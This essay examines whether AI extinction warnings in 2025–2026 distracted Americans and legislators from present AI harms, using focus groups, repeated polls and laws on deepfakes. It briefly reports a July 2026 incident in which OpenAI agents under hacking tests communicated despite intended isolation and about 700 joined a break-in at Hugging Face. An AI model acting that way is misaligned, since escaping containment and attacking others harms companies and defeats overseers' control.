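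Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned people to read about either catastrophe or present harms and then measured their concern about both. Hou and colleagues' Doomsday articles mixed the two subjects, and Seismic's respondents saw messages on every theme.

### What company heads couldn't do and an incident could

The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026 to find a case for AI regulation that would appeal across party lines. It held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a client.

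In the first round, at the end of July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

For the second round, in mid-August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

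Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible fearmongering. This supports the view that disbelief had held them back more than fear of death. The new script was no gentler and still described catastrophe as a threat to humans from AI acting by itself.

But the incident may not be the only reason the new script worked better. Engagious also admitted in it that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random. Focus groups typically have around ten members, so a few talkative or unusually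 anxious people could have made one round look quite different from the other.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script for opponents of regulation and found its arguments weak. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy. But Engagious was looking for a winning argument for regulation, so this wasn't a fair comparison. Opponents would presumably have written a stronger script.

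The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify as either a present or a future AI risk. It was a real attack on a company, so it counts as a harm that AI has already caused, but it also made a future catastrophe easier to imagine. Engagious used it for that purpose in its script, placing it after jobs, privacy and harm to children and before threats to humanity. Engagious had expected from the start that talking about familiar problems would earn the credibility to raise catastrophic ones.

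Seismic's researchers have a similar plan for policy. They hope that anger over chatbots and suicide, for example, will bring about independent audits and pre-release safety tests, which could also catch systems more dangerous than chatbots. They concede that the anger might lead only to age limits for chatbots. A present harm would then use up the political will to deal with a catastrophic one, the reverse of the distraction charge.

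People may not need to believe in catastrophe to support regulation. In the first round, participants backed six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" as a general idea because they distrusted bureaucracy.

### People who already expect the end of the world

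Warnings about extinction also reach people who have their own ideas about how the world will end. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans about such ideas after six pilot studies. Nearly a third expected the world to end within their lifetime. The researchers deliberately recruited Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the share among all Americans may be different.

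*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which participants answered questions about how soon the world would end, whether humans would cause it, whether God or another supernatural force would cause it, how much influence they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each participant then considered one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. The technological kind included unregulated AI. They judged how severe the risk was and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending a huge part of the national budget or imposing martial law.

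People who thought the end of the world was near considered the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause it also saw greater risk, while those who expected a divine ending were less willing to support extreme action. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and other traits.

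This is some evidence against the idea that expecting doom makes people give up. It also makes a finite pool of worry look less likely, since people who expected the world to end soon saw more danger in the risks they were asked to judge. But anxious people may both expect the apocalypse and fear pandemics, and adjusting for neuroticism only partly deals with that. Because the study surveyed existing beliefs, it can't show that persuading people that AI will end the world would make them readier to act. Also, only about 280 people would have answered about technological risks.

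People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, but they also supported more extreme action to prevent it, which puzzled the researchers. Matthew Billet, the lead author, told DW that people can bear distressing threats if they believe that their actions matter and that a utopia will follow. The belief that one's actions matter is close to what fear-appeal researchers call efficacy.

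Billet also says, in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle climate change. His own survey suggests the opposite, at least for Americans who think that the end is near and that humans are causing it.

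## Public opinion and policy during the warnings of 2025 and 2026

Americans' worry about AI's present harms doesn't seem to have fallen as extinction warnings multiplied in 2025 and 2026. On most questions that pollsters asked more than once, worry rose or stayed level. This is evidence against the warnings having greatly distracted the public from present harms, but the warnings' effect can't be isolated because job news, data centres and real incidents were also changing people's minds.

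The loudest warnings came in September 2026, when a researcher quit the AI company Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on America's top AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

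### Questions that pollsters repeated

Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI happen only once, so comparable figures are scarce. The most useful series comes from YouGov, which asks about extinction and present harms in the same survey. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. That November, the figure was 43%.

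The table adds later results from YouGov (2025, 2026) and series from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), Gallup (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier results | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) | 45% (April) |
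| YouGov | Very concerned about misleading deepfakes | 58% (March 2025), 63% (June 2025) | 63% (April) |
| YouGov | Very concerned about dependency on technology | 45% (March 2025), 50% (June 2025) | 49% (April) |
| YouGov | Very concerned about loss of creativity and drive | 44% (March 2025), 49% (June 2025) | 50% (April) |
| YouGov | Workers concerned about losing their job or hours to AI | 35% (July 2023), 35% (June 2025) | 36% (April) |
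| Quinnipiac University Poll | Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24% (May 2023), 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
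| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June) |

Between March 2025 and April 2026, concern about extinction rose by 8 points in YouGov's polls, which is more than chance would usually produce. Concern about deepfakes, dependency and lost creativity rose by 4 to 6 points. These smaller rises could be due to chance, because each person in the 2026 survey rated only ten of fifteen harms, leaving about 730 answers per harm. When YouGov wrote up its June 2025 results, it also picked out worries that had grown, so the table may exaggerate the trend. If people have a finite pool of worry, concern about present harms should have fallen as fear of extinction rose, but these figures make a fall of more than a couple of points unlikely.

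One YouGov result does look like distraction. In August 2024, 48% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. By June 2025 only 31% did, while concern about extinction was rising. However, this question measures expectations rather than worry, and workers' concern about their own jobs barely changed. By April 2026 the share expecting job losses in their industry had risen back to 41%, and concern about extinction hadn't fallen.

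In YouGov's series, concern about extinction was 46% in April 2023 and 45% in April 2026, though it had dropped to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* So the warnings did not produce a lasting rise in that series. But the first poll came days after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, so the 46% may already include some alarm they caused. In the 2026 survey, the extinction question also came after a long list of other questions about AI, which could have affected the answers.

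These opinions may also have moved partly because people hold them loosely. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum post about AI and party politics, argues that when people know nothing about a subject, their answers are easy to sway and don't affect how they vote.

After three years of warnings, present harms still worried more people than extinction did. In April 2026, 18% of Americans were very concerned about extinction, and 63% were very concerned about deepfakes. The lowest figure for a present harm was 37%, for the reinforcement of societal biases.

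The Quinnipiac University Poll's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of September's warnings. In March, 55% expected more harm than good, and in September 53% did, which Quinnipiac calls little changed. If the warnings had distracted many people from everyday harms, this figure would probably have dropped further. But the question covers all such harms together, so concern about a particular one, such as bias or job loss, could have fallen without affecting the total.

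### Did fear of extinction jump in September?

Several other polls asked about catastrophe or present harms, but their questions can't be matched with earlier ones.

In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo, YouGov asked Americans how likely various futures were. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. That is compatible with believing AI will destroy humanity if people imagine humans using AI to destroy each other, but some respondents may just have called every future likely.

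The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) covers present concerns, including jobs and data centres. Fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's survey of American fears, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. The AI Policy Institute, which polls voters about AI regulation, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives details of Politico's September poll.

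| When | Poll | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–27 October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo, in Android Central | 1,770 adults | Most think AI will destroy humanity one day |
| 17 February–20 March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult citizens | 42% expect AI to affect the country badly over ten years; 41% of workers worry about losing their job or hours |
| Spring 2026 | Chapman University, in Marketplace | National sample | AI harming politics is the third most common fear; AI hurting the economy is seventh |
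| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | 27% think extinction by AI is likely |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | 84% agree that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |

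YouGov's 45% from April and Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% from September don't show that fear of extinction rose sharply, because the questions are too different to compare. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about future systems that could potentially threaten human survival, which is easier to agree with. Politico asked about the size of the risk, and someone can call a risk moderate without worrying about it.

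The three polls also differed in how many people were undecided. In YouGov's poll, 18% weren't sure, while about 2% gave no opinion in Quinnipiac's. Excluding YouGov's undecided respondents raises its figure from 45% to 55%, which closes about a third of the gap with Quinnipiac.

No pollster seems to have asked the same extinction question just before and just after the September warnings, so these polls can't show whether there was a large jump.

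The AI Policy Institute's 84% has a different problem, because the question asked respondents to agree or disagree with two claims at once. A voter who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to monitor AI companies might well agree. Another of the institute's questions shows how much wording can matter. 57% of voters chose to ban data centres locally when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and help for displaced workers.

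Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so by themselves. Despite a month of headlines about rogue agents, 52% worried more about humans and 33% more about agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Worrying more about humans isn't quite the same as worrying more about present harms, since a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon could also cause a catastrophe.

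Fear of extinction hasn't made AI a top political issue either. In Jain's figures, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. So few voters chose AI for any reason that fear of extinction can hardly have displaced concern about biased software from their top two issues. It could have done so among the few who chose AI, but the poll doesn't separate their reasons.

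### Spillover or a common cause?

Worries about extinction and present harms both rose between early 2025 and spring 2026. One worry may have increased the other, or something else may have turned people against AI.

A woman whose electricity bill goes up after a data centre opens nearby might come to resent AI companies and tell the next pollster that she is more concerned about deepfakes, jobs and human extinction. Her worry about present harms and her fear of catastrophe would both have grown, even though she had never heard an extinction warning.

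Concern about jobs is a likely common cause. The largest change in the first table between 2025 and 2026 was a 14-point rise in the share of people who expect AI to reduce job opportunities.

In early 2026, 49% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area and 21% supported one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. About 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres.

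Real incidents may also have affected public opinion. The Hugging Face attack happened in July 2026, so it could have influenced the September polls but not the earlier ones.

The timing fits a general change in attitudes toward AI better than it fits spillover from the warnings. The share of Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39%. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls fell and recovered over roughly the same years. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would be bad for society also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. These are only a few results from different pollsters, but opinions about many aspects of AI seem to rise and fall together.

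Pew's figures also make it hard to attribute most of the rise in concern about AI to the warnings. Among people aged 30 and older, most of the rise since 2021 came in the first two years. The warnings began in earnest in spring 2023, near the end of that period, and this group's concern then grew little as they continued. Concern has kept rising only among younger adults. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life, so its figures could miss a change in how people see catastrophe.

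Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* suggests another way to read the polls, in which fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are separate channels of opposition to the same thing and neither needs to cause the other. That seems plausible, because a person can object to a data centre over its water and electricity use without having any opinion about superintelligence.

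Repeated surveys of the same people would help separate these explanations. If spillover is real, people who hear the warnings for the first time should become more worried about deepfakes than similar people who haven't heard them. Surveying different people each time would still help if the questions stayed the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its core questions on AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A third round this autumn would allow a comparison of opinion before and after the September warnings.

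### The charge against the executives

Two days after Amodei's essay, Lennard (2026) restated the charge in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She argues that such warnings offer a "highly convenient" way of avoiding the harms that AI is already known to cause, but she doesn't try to settle whether the executives believe their own warnings.

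Lennard relies mainly on timing and motive. She argues that the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and cities were banning AI from classrooms. She also points out that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from investment in AI safety.

The timing is suggestive but has other explanations. The executives spoke out two months after the Hugging Face attack, which would have given them a reason to worry even without opposition to data centres. The opposition Lennard describes also grew after more than three years of extinction warnings, so those warnings evidently didn't prevent it. September's warnings could still weaken it, but it is too early to tell.

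The argument that AI leaders are issuing the warnings as a marketing stunt hasn't persuaded most of the public. Landymore reports that 26% believed it in Politico's poll. But the leaders' motives don't determine whether the warnings distract officials.

The "visibility gap" that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe doesn't depend on anyone's motives. For example, a regulator might receive hundreds of complaints about hiring software while its published strategy discusses only bioweapons and loss of control. Polls wouldn't reveal this gap if citizens were still as worried about hiring software as before.

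### What legislators have done

Congress has acted on at least one present harm during the years of extinction warnings. In May 2025, two years after the extinction statement, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which punishes people who post intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Senators have also introduced the No Fakes Act, which would make social media companies remove unauthorised deepfakes more generally, according to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds*.

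In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligent AI. The Blaze reports that Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. The risk of extinction was getting attention in Washington, but the law already in force dealt with deepfakes.

The Take It Down Act is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings leave no room for laws on present harms. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that they leave less room, because the Act was an easy case. In Boston University's survey, 80% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats wanted platforms to be required to remove unauthorised deepfakes, and legislators usually find time for something so popular.

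Biased hiring software would be a better test, since far fewer people are very concerned about bias than about deepfakes. If talk of extinction leads Congress to neglect any present harms, it will probably be those like biased hiring, which draw less public pressure. A bill on hiring software could stall in committee with few people noticing, but it might have stalled even without the talk of extinction.

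Much of the action on present harms is local, like the classroom bans that Lennard mentions, so counting only federal laws would overstate any neglect. This also means that concern about catastrophe could damage work on present harms through federal legislation. Politicians in Washington are debating whether federal rules should override state laws on AI. If Congress required strict safety tests for the most powerful models and, in return, gave companies a clause cancelling state laws on bias and privacy, existing protections would disappear however much attention they had received.

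Many voters would dislike such a deal. Only 16% told the AI Policy Institute that they would bar states from regulating AI. The split was closer when YouGov asked about letting the federal government block state laws, with 31% in favour, 40% against and 30% unsure.

### How to test the institutional charge

A proper test would measure how much money, hearing time and news space went to each kind of risk, starting several years before the warnings of 2023. Grunewald's 2023 data came too early to detect a slow loss of attention to present harms.

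The test would also need a comparison case. Here is an invented example using hours of congressional hearings:

| Subject | Hours a year before the warnings | Hours a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased software | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Children and social media | 20 | 32 | +12 |

The warnings may have reduced hearings on biased software even though those hearings increased by 6 hours a year. If interest in technology was rising generally, they might have increased by 12 hours without the warnings, as hearings on the comparison subject did. The estimated effect of the warnings is then 6 − 12, or a loss of 6 hours a year. This assumes that the two subjects would have followed the same trend without the warnings, which researchers could test by checking whether they moved together in earlier years.

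Finding a good comparison would be the hardest part. Hearings on extinction might take time from hearings on social media as well as from those on AI's present harms, in which case comparing the two subjects would understate the damage. Researchers could instead compare countries or American states where the warnings received different amounts of coverage. But places with heavy coverage may also have larger AI industries, and so more present harms to discuss.

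Researchers would have to decide in advance how to classify borderline cases, such as a hearing on the Hugging Face attack. They should also record which subjects got less time as discussion of extinction took up more.

Researchers can use the September 2026 warnings to look for an effect a second time. If hearings and funding for work on bias fell behind the comparison case after the 2023 warnings, and further behind after the 2026 warnings, coincidence would be a less likely explanation.
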